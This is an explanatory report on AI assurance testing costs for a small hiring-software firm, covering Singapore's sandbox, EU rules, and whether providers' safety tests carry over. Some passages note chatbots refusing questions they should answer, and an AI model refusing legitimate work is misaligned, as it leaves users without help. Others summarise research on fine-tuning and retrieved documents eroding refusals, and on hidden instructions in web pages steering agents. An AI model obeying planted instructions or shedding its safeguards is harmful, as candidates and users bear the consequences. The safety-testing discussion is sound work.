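Each deployer first chose the risks that mattered most to it. Changi General Hospital's application summarised medical reports and recommended follow-up for each patient. The tester, SoftServe, compared the facts the application extracted with a medical expert's version, then ran those facts through the decision tree in the medical guidelines, so it could tell a misread report from a wrong recommendation. At Changi Airport, two testers sent a chatbot thousands of hostile prompts, generated unusual customer questions, and checked whether the chatbot refused questions it should have answered.

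Many of the tests took 50 to 100 hours in total over two to four weeks, though a few took hundreds of hours. Testers spent much of the schedule deciding what to test, so most ran only a few hundred cases. Computing costs seem to have been small, though participants did not report them consistently.

Test data caused the most trouble. Thirteen of the 17 pairs struggled to find or generate suitable cases. Even the hospital, which had historical records, needed new annotations before it could use those records for automated tests. Five pairs had problems with confidentiality or security, and four had difficulty getting enough time from experts. Nicolas Miailhe of the testing firm PRISM Eval complained about the cost and complexity of testing, particularly for organisations without much expertise or a large security budget.

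### The successor programme

The pilot became a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. Despite its name, it provides no software environment, and participants run the tests on their own systems. They have up to three months and receive no regulatory approval at the end, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Sandbox*.

Some testers had worked for free in return for a chance to try their methods on real products and meet possible customers, which is a poor basis for a permanent service. AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* explains that guidance and introductions are free but testers may charge, especially if they have already done a free test. The foundation was working towards paying part of the deployer's bill, on conditions that included testing in Singapore.

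By May 2026, the pilot and its successor had covered 30 applications, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). Besides the two hiring products, these included Earlybird's accounting agents, which read invoices and match them to bank payments. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Agents for Financial Accounting and Reporting*, the tester used about 100 documents, some of which it had blurred, rotated or filled with malicious instructions.

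| Application | Deployer's time | Tester's time | Tester's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAVOS | 100 hours | 120 hours | 55% |
| JobStreet's matching feature | 4 days | 40 days | 91% |
| Earlybird's accounting agents | 3 days | 25 days | 89% |

If we assume eight-hour days and the example firm's budgeted rate of $50 to $100 an hour, each test took $11,000 to $35,000 worth of labour. If the tester worked for free, the deployer's share would be $1,200 to $10,000, which a 20-person firm could easily afford.

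These totals are far below the example firm's budget, mainly because the tests supported fewer claims. Neither hiring test compared the product's judgements of who was suitable with recruiters' judgements, so nobody had to label thousands of CVs. Asenion drew invented CVs from its own library of 50,000 and checked whether SAVOS treated candidates of different sex and race alike. It tested attacks on the chat feature until one succeeded or until it was 95% confident that the failure rate was at most 1%. Reaching that confidence takes about 300 tests without a failure for each type of risk, by the rule of three.

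When Asenion tested it, SAVOS ran on several of Anthropic's models, including Sonnet 4.5, which impress.ai rented through Amazon. SAVOS will need another test once Amazon stops offering Sonnet 4.5. That test should be cheaper because SAVOS is already connected to Asenion's tools.

### Choosing a tester

A small firm that hires outside experts may find it hard to judge their work. For example, if an application fails on 0.01% of prompts, a tester needs about 92,000 prompts to have a 99.99% chance of seeing a failure. In its contribution to the pilot's report, the testing firm Guardrails AI put the number at about 10,000, which would reveal a failure only 63% of the time.

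Singapore announced an accreditation scheme for testing firms in May 2026 and planned to open it in the third quarter. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* describes specialist testing as still in short supply. Accreditation lasts 12 months and is free, which should make it easier for small testing firms to join. It covers a firm's competence in a defined area, not the safety of the products the firm tests.

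### The limits of Singapore's evidence

The Singapore programmes show that an outside firm can test a real product within a few weeks or months, and roughly how much work that takes. They provide less evidence of what an ordinary small firm would do without help, because the participants volunteered and many were large organisations, such as Standard Chartered bank and the drug company MSD. The programmes also had no comparison group of firms that had to find and pay a tester themselves.

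The programmes also don't show how often testing finds serious faults, because results stay confidential unless participants choose to share them. Earlybird's case study reports that its agents worked reliably, but gives no scores. Participants joined partly to advertise their efforts, so they had little reason to publish poor results.

The entry rules also favour unusual products. AI Verify Foundation requires each application to add something new to its knowledge, such as a type of product or risk that it has not covered before. This makes sense for a programme meant for learning, but the example firm would be bringing another hiring tool and might not get in unless its test raised a new problem.

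### European facilities and sandboxes

The European Union and its member states fund four networks of Testing and Experimentation Facilities, with a total budget of more than €220 million over five years. Companies can use them to test AI products in realistic conditions in healthcare, manufacturing, farming and food, and city services. The facilities could help a start-up whose product summarises medical reports, but none of the four networks specialises in recruitment.

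The EU AI Act also requires regulatory sandboxes, in which a regulator supervises a firm for a limited time while it develops and tests a product, and advises it on what the law requires. Small firms can take part for free, apart from exceptional costs. If they follow the regulator's guidance in good faith, they avoid administrative fines under the Act, but they remain liable for any harm to other people.

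National authorities must set up at least one sandbox by 2 August 2027, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). The EU postponed this deadline by a year in the same amendments that delayed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027. If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day, the example firm will have four months to get a place, test its product and fix any problems before those duties begin.

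The EU's AI Office may also open its own sandbox, with priority for small and medium-sized firms. It would cover systems under Article 75(1) of the Act, mainly those whose provider also built the underlying model. The example firm rents its model, so it would probably need to use a national sandbox. A regulator's advice could help it avoid testing the wrong things, but the firm would still have to label its CVs.

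### Who would pay for a shared test set

Labelling is the firm's largest expense and the one that sharing could reduce most. Labelling 3,070 CVs costs about $51,000 in the low case, but the labels can be copied for almost nothing. If ten vendors of CV assistants split the work equally, each would pay about $5,100.

Economists call a published test set a public good, because one firm's use leaves just as much for others and nobody can stop a firm from using it without paying. Such a set is hard to fund because each firm would prefer to let the others pay. Suppose the labelled CVs cost $51,000 and are worth $20,000 to each of the ten vendors. The vendors would gain $200,000 together, but none would pay for the set alone. A trade association could collect contributions, or a government could fund the set from taxes.

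Testing firms avoid the problem by keeping their tests private and selling their services. Asenion can use its library of CVs for many clients, so each client pays only part of the cost of making it. Selling tests this way also gives testers a reason not to share, and some testers in the Singapore pilot were reluctant to publish details of their methods.

Even vendors with enough money might struggle to find data they could lawfully share. Real CVs contain personal information, and employers may not want competitors to see whom they rejected. JobStreet's test used no real candidate data. Invented CVs avoid the privacy problem, but recruiters still have to judge which invented candidates are suitable.

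A test set made for one country may not suit another. To test SAVOS for use in Singapore, Asenion had to create an additional set of CVs that matched the make-up of the country's population. Fourtitude, which tested a customer-service chatbot in the Singapore programme, had to cover sensitivities about religion, race, politics and royalty. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Reflections, Insights and Readiness for 2026* (2025) reports Fourtitude's conclusion that safeguards can't simply be copied from one setting to another. A Thai company tested its chatbot in Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai written in Roman letters. Partnership on AI's *Closing the Assurance Divide* (2026) notes that developing countries often face such differences while also lacking skilled testers.

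Publishing a test set also makes it less useful over time, because model providers may train on its cases, even by accident, and developers may tune their products to them. MLCommons keeps AILuminate's official prompts secret and publishes a separate practice set. But someone then has to run the official test for everyone, so sharing it costs money.

Test sets also need maintenance, because job requirements change and users find mistakes in the answers. Replacing a tenth of the 3,070 CVs each year would cost about $5,100 in the low case, and no vendor is obliged to pay. Even the team behind the well-known Holistic Agent Leaderboard has paused tests of new models to focus on measuring reliability, according to Hugging Face. A firm that relies on someone else's free tests may therefore have to take over the work itself, possibly while its provider is retiring the model it uses.

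## Whether the model provider's tests can stand in for the deployer's

The company that trained the example firm's model tested it before selling access, and such testing is often very expensive. If the results held for every product that uses the model, the firm could cite them and skip much of its own testing.

### The case for testing at the source

A provider can spread the cost of a test over all its customers. Suppose 10,000 firms rent a model, and testing whether it gives useful help with making a pathogen costs $1 million, or $100 per firm. If each firm instead ran a crude $5,000 version of the test, they would spend $50 million in total to learn much the same thing.

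Small firms lack the resources to run the best tests of this kind. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which novices attempted five laboratory tasks with either help from language models or only the internet. The trial took 39 four-hour sessions in a biosafety laboratory. One of its funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading model developers set up.

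Providers' terms of service can also prevent customers from testing for dangerous behaviour. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) left out commercial models because its harmful questions would have broken the providers' rules. OpenAI flagged the account of Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), apparently because some of the test prompts for *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* asked for political persuasion.

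The provider can also fix the problems it finds by retraining the model, and every customer gets the improvement. The example firm can only rewrite its instructions, add a filter or rent a different model.

Economists would call the provider the "least cost avoider" of such harms, the party that can prevent them most cheaply. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), and it suggests that the law should hold that party responsible. For other harms, the least cost avoider may be the deployer. The Regulatory Review's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users’ Securities Violations* argues that a stockbroker using a general AI model can prevent breaches of securities law more cheaply than the model's developer can, because the stockbroker has a compliance team.

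The same is true of a false promise in one of Version B's letters. The provider could train the model never to offer anyone a job, but that would make it less useful to customers who want help writing job offers. The employer could have recruiters read every letter, but that would take hundreds of hours a year. The example firm could probably write a filter in a few days that holds back any letter containing an offer, so the firm is the cheapest avoider of this harm, even though the provider is far richer.

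### Safeguards after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a provider's model further on a firm's own examples. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that this could weaken a model's safeguards even when the examples were harmless. Fraser and colleagues recount that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 gave more harmful answers after training on ordinary questions and answers. Other researchers deliberately removed the safeguards from versions of Llama 2 by training them on harmful examples. These models had refused every unsafe instruction before the training, but refused only about 1% afterward.

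Fraser and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning on harmless data with two small open models, from Meta and Mistral. They used two sets of 14,624 ordinary questions and answers, then gave the models 440 unsafe instructions. After fine-tuning on either set, both models complied substantially more often than before.

The amount of damage also varied by chance. When the team trained Meta's model five times on the same data, changing only the random starting point, the share of unsafe instructions it followed ranged from 73% to 82% at one stage of training. A firm that retrains its model on the same data therefore can't assume that the results of its last safety test still hold.

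OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, became slightly safer after fine-tuning through OpenAI's own interface, and the log recorded a safety check by OpenAI. Fraser and colleagues took this as a sign that OpenAI had added safeguards to the service. If so, it supports the case for having providers fix such problems, since one provider's change protects thousands of customers who may not know about them. Fine-tuning the model cost the researchers $17 or $38, depending on the data, so even the smallest firm can afford it.

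Training a model on specialist material can raise or lower its safety. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, compared two medical models with the general models they were built from. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the smaller model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the larger one. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no significant overall benefit from medical fine-tuning. One family of models became safer, three became less safe, and in another the effect depended on the model's size.

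### Safeguards with added documents

The example firm does not fine-tune its model, but it does put documents in the prompt. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested how this affects safeguards. The researchers put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, first alone and then with five Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program picked for each question. An AI judge marked each answer safe or unsafe.

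Eight of the eleven models behaved markedly differently when given documents, mostly for the worse. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without documents and 9.2% with them. Harmful content in the documents was rarely the cause. Only 5.3% of the sets contained a harmful answer, and Llama-3-8B still gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time when the documents were harmless. In one case, a model turned a passage about police tracking cars by GPS into advice on avoiding the police.

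However, the models that were safest without documents were mostly still the safest with them. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of questions without documents and 0.7% with harmless ones, while GPT-4o's rate rose from 3.6% to 11.4%. Providers' results would therefore have helped a firm choose between these models, but they would have been a poor guide to how often the firm's finished product gave unsafe answers. All eleven models date from 2024 or earlier.

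Indira Saravanan and Fraser separated the effect of a document's topic from the effect of its content. They gave five open models 346 harmful questions under four conditions:

- no documents
- documents that included the answer
- documents on the same topic without the answer
- random harmless documents

Most of the drop in safety came from giving the models documents that contained the answer. Llama-3.1-8B gave the correct harmful answer to 6.4% of questions without documents and 41.3% with the page that contained the answer. With pages that were only on the same topic, three of the five models were about as safe as they had been without documents, or safer. The models were safest with random pages, so a longer prompt alone does not weaken safeguards. The models' safety ranking without documents did not always hold when they had the answer. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, for example, fell from third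 safest to least safe.

This failure poses little risk to the example firm because CVs and job advertisements rarely contain instructions for making explosives. Version B is at greater risk because it reads web pages that strangers wrote.

### Safeguards inside a scaffold

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared six models on four public tests of bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered much the same questions directly and through three scaffolds, giving 60,112 scored answers in total.

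Two of the scaffolds lowered the average safety score by only 0.8 points. In one of them, ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and acting, much as Version B does. The third scaffold, map-reduce, lowered the score by 7.3 points. It splits each question into parts, gives the parts to separate workers and combines their answers. When it split multiple-choice questions, it usually dropped the answer options, so the workers answered a different kind of question from the one in the test.

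Changing questions from multiple choice to open-ended, with no scaffold, moved scores by about 5 to 20 points on most of the tests, so at least part of the fall comes from how the test measures safety. A buyer still faces the same practical problem, because a score from one format is a weak guide to behaviour in another.

The averages also hide large differences between models. With map-reduce, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower on sycophancy, while Meta's Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher on the same questions, so a firm can't use a standard correction to adjust the provider's score for its own scaffold. Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test.

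### When people use the model

In a randomised study by Bean and colleagues, 1,298 members of the public read medical scenarios and decided what might be wrong with the patient and what kind of care to seek. Some used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever sources they liked. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models identified the right condition in 94.9% of scenarios when the researchers tested them alone. People using the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was no better than the control group.

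The model's knowledge and refusals were the same in both tests, but people left out symptoms, or received a mixture of good and bad suggestions and chose the wrong one. Tests with simulated patients did not predict these failures either, so a provider can't catch them just by adding simulated users to its own tests.

Experts also misjudge a model's advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared 736 pairs of physicians' answers, given without and with a model's help. Physicians switched to the right answer 64.3% of the time when they were wrong and the model was right, and resisted the model's bad advice 64.6% of the time when they were right and it was wrong.

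When physicians thought a cited source supported the model's answer, their adoption of good advice rose from 34% to 77%, but their resistance to bad advice fell from 92% to 35%. Version A gives recruiters a few lines of reasons with each score, which might have a similar effect. The example firm decides how to present those reasons, so the provider's tests could not measure how recruiters respond to them.

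The firm's instructions also affect how a model behaves. Hua and colleagues gave three models four invented patients whose first messages made a possible emergency sound minor. In 9 of 12 conversations, the model recommended home care before the patient had answered any questions. This never happened when the models were given a short instruction to ask questions first. The researchers ran each case only once per condition, so the numbers are rough, but the firm could cause or prevent such behaviour with a paragraph that the provider never sees.

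### A vendor's figures in the hospital

Hospitals had the same difficulty with software they bought before language models became common. Epic, a large American supplier of medical records systems, sells a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported a score of 0.76 to 0.83, based on three sites. The score is the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

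In 2021, Wong and colleagues published an outside test on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system, where the model scored 0.63. It missed 67% of patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three outside studies and found a similar score of 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that single results ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, so the model did as well as Epic had reported at some hospitals and worse than chance at others.

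Epic later released a second version of its sepsis model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and found scores between 0.82 and 0.92. The vendor could improve the product for everyone, which is consistent with the case for upstream testing. But results still varied a lot between institutions, most alerts were false, and the study recommended that each hospital run its own test.

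Employers disagree about who is suitable for a job, just as hospitals differ in their patients and in how they record sepsis. So a test score from the model provider, or even from the example firm's first ten customers, may not hold for the eleventh. An employer that relies on a vendor's bias audit takes the same risk.

### A dispute over election answers

In October 2026, before the US midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good published a test of seven AI services. Its *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) reports that 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

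Anthropic had reported much better figures six months earlier in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). Two of its models responded appropriately to 100% and 99.8% of 600 election prompts. Half were harmful requests that the models should refuse, and half were legitimate ones that they should help with. A model could give the wrong deadline in answer to a legitimate question and still pass, as long as it didn't refuse. Anthropic also measured how often its models searched the web when asked about the midterms (92% and 95% of the time), but not whether their answers were correct.

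NPR reported Anthropic's response to the test in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (November 2026). Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, which firms pay to use when building products. The testers said they got comparable results on the web version.

The dispute matters to deployers whichever side is right. If the developer interface lacked the safeguards, every firm that builds a voting guide on it must add its own. Anthropic describes two of them as features of Claude.ai, its chat product: standing instructions on political neutrality and a banner that sends voters to a reliable source. If the web version did as badly as the developer interface, the safeguards did little for accuracy, and a firm that copied them would still give voters wrong dates.

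In 2024, the news site Proof News tested five models through developer interfaces and found many inaccurate answers about voting. According to its follow-up article, *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*, Meta and Google replied that their chat products would better reflect their work on accuracy, and Anthropic said its safeguards would reach its chatbot first. Some chat answers were better. Through the developer interface, GPT-4 had told the testers they could wear a MAGA hat to vote in Texas, while ChatGPT correctly explained that the law forbids it. The tests took place weeks apart and used different models, so the interface may not fully explain the difference.

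Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that when the outlet asked Meta how developers should handle election questions, Meta pointed to a guide for its Llama 2 model that did not mention elections.

### Which results the firm can use

The provider's tests are less useful the more a property depends on the deployer's data, tools and users rather than on the model.

| Property | Does the provider's result carry over? | What the example firm still has to do |
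|---|---|---|
| Dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a weapon | Mostly, unless the firm fine-tunes the model or supplies the knowledge in documents | Almost nothing for a CV assistant |
| Refusing harmful requests | Roughly, as a guide to which model is safer | Try some harmful requests on the finished product |
| Bias on public question sets | Weakly | Swap names on CVs and compare suitable candidates |
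| Accuracy | Not to local data | Label CVs from its customers' kinds of jobs |
| Safe use of tools | Only partly, because the firm chooses the tools | Test Version B with its real permissions |
| Effects on users | No | Observe recruiters and candidates using the product |

The provider's test results for dangerous knowledge carry over best, because adding a CV to the prompt does not give the model any new knowledge of biology. Results for refusals are less certain to carry over, but checking them is cheap. At the mid-range prices used earlier, 300 runs of Version A cost about $3. The firm should check the provider's terms before running them.

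Tool permissions are different because the firm can often remove a danger without measuring it. A provider may report how often its model follows hostile instructions hidden in a web page, but the harm those instructions can do depends on what the product is allowed to do. If Version B can only draft letters, a hidden instruction can at worst produce a bad draft, but if it can also send them, the bad letter can reach a candidate. Requiring a recruiter to approve each letter makes the product safer but takes up the recruiter's time.

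The firm budgeted only for testing its own product, and the provider's tests replace almost none of that work. They do save the firm the additional cost of testing for dangerous knowledge, which it could not have afforded.

### What the law makes providers pass down

Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to keep two sets of documents. One, which regulators can ask for, describes how they trained and tested the model and gives the test results. The other is for firms that build products on the model, and it must help them understand the model's capabilities and limitations and meet their own legal duties.

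An annex to the Act lists the minimum contents of the second set, including the tasks the model is meant for, the uses its provider allows, the technical means of connecting it to a product, and the type and origin of its training data. Test results are not on the list. The firm might argue that it can't understand the model's limitations without them, but the regulator has a clearer right to see them than the firm does. Providers of free, open models don't have to produce either set unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

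Article 25 also requires the maker of a high-risk product and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the maker needs to comply with the Act. This gives the 20-person firm a reason to ask its model provider for test results but not much bargaining power, since a provider with thousands of small customers will probably offer them all the same contract.

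The article can also move responsibility from one company to another. An employer that puts its own name on the CV assistant becomes its legal provider and takes on the heavier duties. The same can happen if an employer turns a general chatbot into a CV screener. The chatbot's maker must then supply information and reasonable technical access, but it can avoid this duty by clearly stating in its terms that customers may not use its system for high-risk purposes.

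Some state laws in the United States apply to the companies that develop the models. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers to publish frameworks and to report incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). A similar law in Illinois also takes effect at the start of 2027. It will be the first state law to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

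These laws put no duties on the example firm and give it little information about hiring. They mainly address catastrophic risk, which California defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A CV assistant that wrongly rejects thousands of women does not meet that definition.

Rules for deployers alone would have the opposite weakness. Fast Company Middle East compares them to a food safety law that requires restaurants to inspect every ingredient but places no requirements on suppliers, who might then become careless. Researchers have also studied this problem using economic models of regulation at each layer.

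### What a system card gives a deployer

A system card, or model card, is a provider's report on a model, usually published at release. It typically covers the model's abilities, refusals, dangerous knowledge and known weaknesses. The example firm can use it to decide which models to try and what to test first. If a card reports that a model tends to agree with users, for instance, the firm could check whether Version A raises a candidate's score when the recruiter sounds enthusiastic.

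According to Gringras, the safety scores in model cards come from direct calls to the model, with no scaffold. Gringras found that a model can score 90% on a bias test with multiple-choice answers and 99% on the same questions without the answer choices. A firm might be tempted to advertise the 99%, but neither figure measures how the model ranks CVs.

If a card gives only overall scores, the firm can't pick out the questions that resemble its own work. The firm also needs to know which safeguards are part of the model and which belong to the provider's chat product, as the election dispute shows.

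Finally, a system card describes a particular model, but some developer services don't tie customers to one. Hua and colleagues used OpenAI's chat-latest, which runs whichever model OpenAI assigns to that name. A firm that builds on such a service can't tell from the name which system card currently applies to its product.

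## What mandated testing is forecast to cost

The example firm also has to budget for the EU AI Act. Forecasts of a small company's compliance costs range from about €6,000 to €400,000 per product, and both figures come from the same 2021 study.

### How the EU built its forecast

While drafting the AI Act, the European Commission hired the research institute CEPS and two consultancies to estimate what the Act would cost. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) used the Standard Cost Model, a common way for governments to price new rules. The researchers listed the tasks each requirement would create, estimated how many minutes each task would take, and multiplied the time by a wage of €32 an hour. They then added purchases and extra staff. Their reference product was an AI system that cost €170,000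 to develop.

| Requirement | Working time | Purchases and extra staff | Yearly cost per product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 86 hours | none | €2,763 |
| Documents and records | 37 hours | €3,200 | €4,390 |
| Information for users | 113 hours | none | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | 27 hours | €6,900 | €7,764 |
| Accuracy, robustness and security | 79 hours | €8,200 | €10,733 |
| Total | 343 hours | €18,300 | €29,277 |

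Most of the testing is in the last requirement. Only 20 of its 79 hours are for accuracy, which includes calculating a score, explaining it in plain language and obtaining outside test data. Two recruiters could label about 60 CVs in 20 hours of work, but the example firm's smallest test needs 384. The extra staff time in that row, a twentieth of a data scientist's year, would not be enough to label the rest. At a workshop on the estimates, most of the experts thought €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists. They also warned that testing might cost more than the team assumed, because no common procedures existed.

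Proving compliance costs extra. Renda and colleagues estimated that an outside examination of a single product would cost €23,000, including the firm's own paperwork. The alternative was to build a quality management system and have an outside body audit it. To estimate that cost, they relied on Koen Cobbaert, a health software expert at Philips, who described a company with 100 employees launching one medical device. If the company started with no quality system, it would pay between €193,000 and €330,050, and then €71,400 a year. Most of the yearly sum is the salary of one full-time employee who maintains the system.

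Six of the 11 people who answered a survey at the workshop considered Cobbaert's figures the most realistic. That is weak support for figures that later dominated the debate. The figures are also for an industry with unusually strict rules.

### The dispute over €400,000

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, publicized these estimates in 2021. In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Benjamin Mueller wrote that a typical small or mid-sized company with a high-risk system would face costs of up to €400,000. That would be about 40% of the profits of a business with a turnover of €10 million.

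CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) replied that the Center had probably just added €330,000 and €71,400. That addition is defensible, because Renda and colleagues had done it themselves, giving a first-year total of €264,400 to €401,450 for Cobbaert's company. But the Center was wrong to call the company typical. The €400,000 is the top of the range for a 100-person firm that starts with no quality system and pays for outside audits. Mueller also applied it to companies that "deploy" a system, although the Act requires only providers to have a quality management system.

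A larger flaw in the €31 billion estimate is that the Center appears to have applied a 17% cost rate to all AI investment in the EU. That rate is the table's €29,277 divided by the reference product's €170,000. CEPS objected that the main duties cover only high-risk systems, which it assumed to be about a tenth of the total, and that companies already do some of the required work. With both corrections, the study's higher projections for 2021 to 2025 add up to about €2.4 billion.

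In its impact assessment, the European Commission estimated the cost at around €10,000 per high-risk system, the sum of the first three rows of the table. It left out human oversight because the customer pays for that, and accuracy and robustness because a company following standard practice already has to make sure its product works. It then subtracted the cost of other work that companies would do regardless, which reduced the estimate to €6,000 to €7,000. For products that need an outside assessor, a review of their documents would add €3,000 to €7,500.

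In *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, Haataja and Bryson point out that the Center missed the difference between the study and the impact assessment, which deliberately excludes some of the study's costs. But those exclusions make the Commission's figure a poor guide for a small firm. It omits almost all the cost of the testing that the Act requires, and the entire cost of setting up a quality management system, which every provider of a high-risk system must have, even one that needs no outside assessor.

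### How much depends on what a firm already has

Renda and colleagues also offered a formula for companies with up to 100 employees:

total cost = fixed cost + variable cost × (number of employees / 100)

They assumed that half of most set-up and audit costs is the same for every firm and the other half grows with the number of staff. This rough guess makes it possible to estimate the 20-person firm's costs from their itemised figures.

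| The 20-person firm's starting point | First-year cost |
|---|---|
| No quality or security system, outside audits | €187,000 to €269,000 |
| No quality or security system, no outside audits | €137,000 to €197,000 |
| Quality system in place, no outside audits | €29,000 to €41,000 |
| Quality and security systems in place, no outside audits | €11,000 to €23,000 |

The last row is close to the Commission's €10,000, and the first is fairly close to the Center's figure. The biggest drop is between the second and third rows, where the firm avoids both the set-up cost and the €62,400 salary of the person in charge. Renda and colleagues considered that salary a normal expense for a company that already had a quality system, although in their own table they include it for companies with and without such a system.

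The security system is a separate set of procedures for protecting information. The study predicted that it would become best practice under the Act, as it had for medical devices. A recruitment software firm may already have a security system because large employers often ask for one, but it is less likely to have the kind of quality system that medical-device makers use.

### The Commission's 2025 estimates

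In the *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied a proposal to simplify the Act, European Commission officials conceded that there were still no reliable calculations of the Act's compliance costs, since most of it did not yet apply. They repeated the 2021 figures of €10,000 and €3,000 to €7,500.

Their new evidence was a survey of companies that had volunteered to follow parts of the Act early. It ran for two weeks in September 2025 and drew 44 responses, nearly half of them from companies with more than 750 employees. Respondents were asked how much more compliance would cost without harmonised standards, the technical documents that set out how a firm can show that it complies. The European standards bodies had missed their August 2025 deadline for these. Of the respondents, 20% expected an increase of over 80%, 13% expected 50% to 80%, and 27% expected 20% to 50%,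 while the rest gave no figure.

From these answers the officials calculated an average increase of 34%, or €68 million to €204 million a year across the EU. The 34% can be reproduced by counting the first group as 80%, using the midpoint for the next two, and treating the 40% who gave no figure as if they expected no increase at all:

0.20 × 80 + 0.133 × 65 + 0.267 × 35 + 0.40 × 0 ≈ 34

Among respondents who gave a figure, the average is 57%. The percentages are consistent with 15 or 30 respondents, not 44, so the estimate may be based on guesses from as few as nine companies.

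The officials expected all their changes to the AI Act to save €297 million to €433 million a year. Between half and three quarters of the savings would come from dropping a duty to ensure that staff understand AI, at an assumed €1,000 per company. They also wanted to let about 7,000 more small and medium-sized companies use a simplified quality management system. This would probably help the example firm more than any other change, but the savings estimate does not include it.

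The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) criticises the Commission for counting savings but not costs, and for skipping a full impact assessment. Its clearest example is a plan to stop requiring providers to register systems they consider exempt from the high-risk rules. The Commission expected this to save €100 per company, or €148,500 a year in total. Finding wrongly exempted systems without the register could easily have cost regulators more. Companies that had already prepared for the original deadline might also have to pay to adapt again.

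Lawmakers kept the registration duty in a simpler form, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). They also softened the staff-training duty instead of removing it, so at least some of the forecast savings will not occur.

### An assessor's price list

Assessors have since begun to publish real prices. BSI's *Fees for Conformity Assessment* (2025) lists what the British standards organisation plans to charge for checking a high-risk system under the Act. The application fee is €6,535, and the lowest annual management fee is €2,720. The daily rate is €2,390 for assessing the quality system and €4,356 for assessing the technical file (the documents, data and model).

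With three days for each assessment, the total is:

6,535 + 2,720 + 7,170 + 13,068 = €29,493

A micro firm gets 20% off and would pay about €23,600. The example firm has 20 employees, which makes it "small" under EU definitions, so it gets 15% off and would pay about €25,100.

Three days is BSI's minimum for the technical file but only an assumption for the quality system. The 2021 study allowed 21 to 42 days for a 100-person company, and its formula would give the example firm at least 12 or 13 days. At BSI's rates, 12.5 days would raise the bill to about €44,000. Even the shortest technical file review costs €11,100 after the discount, well above the €3,000 to €7,500 that the Commission was still quoting a month after BSI issued its prices.

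But few firms will need to pay these fees. Compliance Kit's *Conformity Assessment (Article 43 EU AI Act)*, a vendor's guide, explains that providers of systems for most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act may do the assessment themselves. The main exception is biometrics, such as face recognition. Hiring tools can be self-assessed, so the example firm would need an outside assessor only if it chose to have one or its customers insisted.

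BSI may not yet be able to perform these assessments either. When it published the fees, it was still working towards becoming a notified body, the legal status that an outside assessor needs. BSI (2026) announced in March that it had received a temporary accreditation from the Dutch accreditation council, limited to biometric systems, but did not claim to be a notified body. Accreditation alone does not confer that status, because a national authority must also formally report the body to the Commission and the other member states, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Notification*.

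### The law after the 2026 amendments

The amendments to the Act came into force on 27 July 2026. They moved the deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems, including hiring tools, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The deadline for AI used as a safety component in regulated products, such as medical devices and toys, is 2 August 2028.

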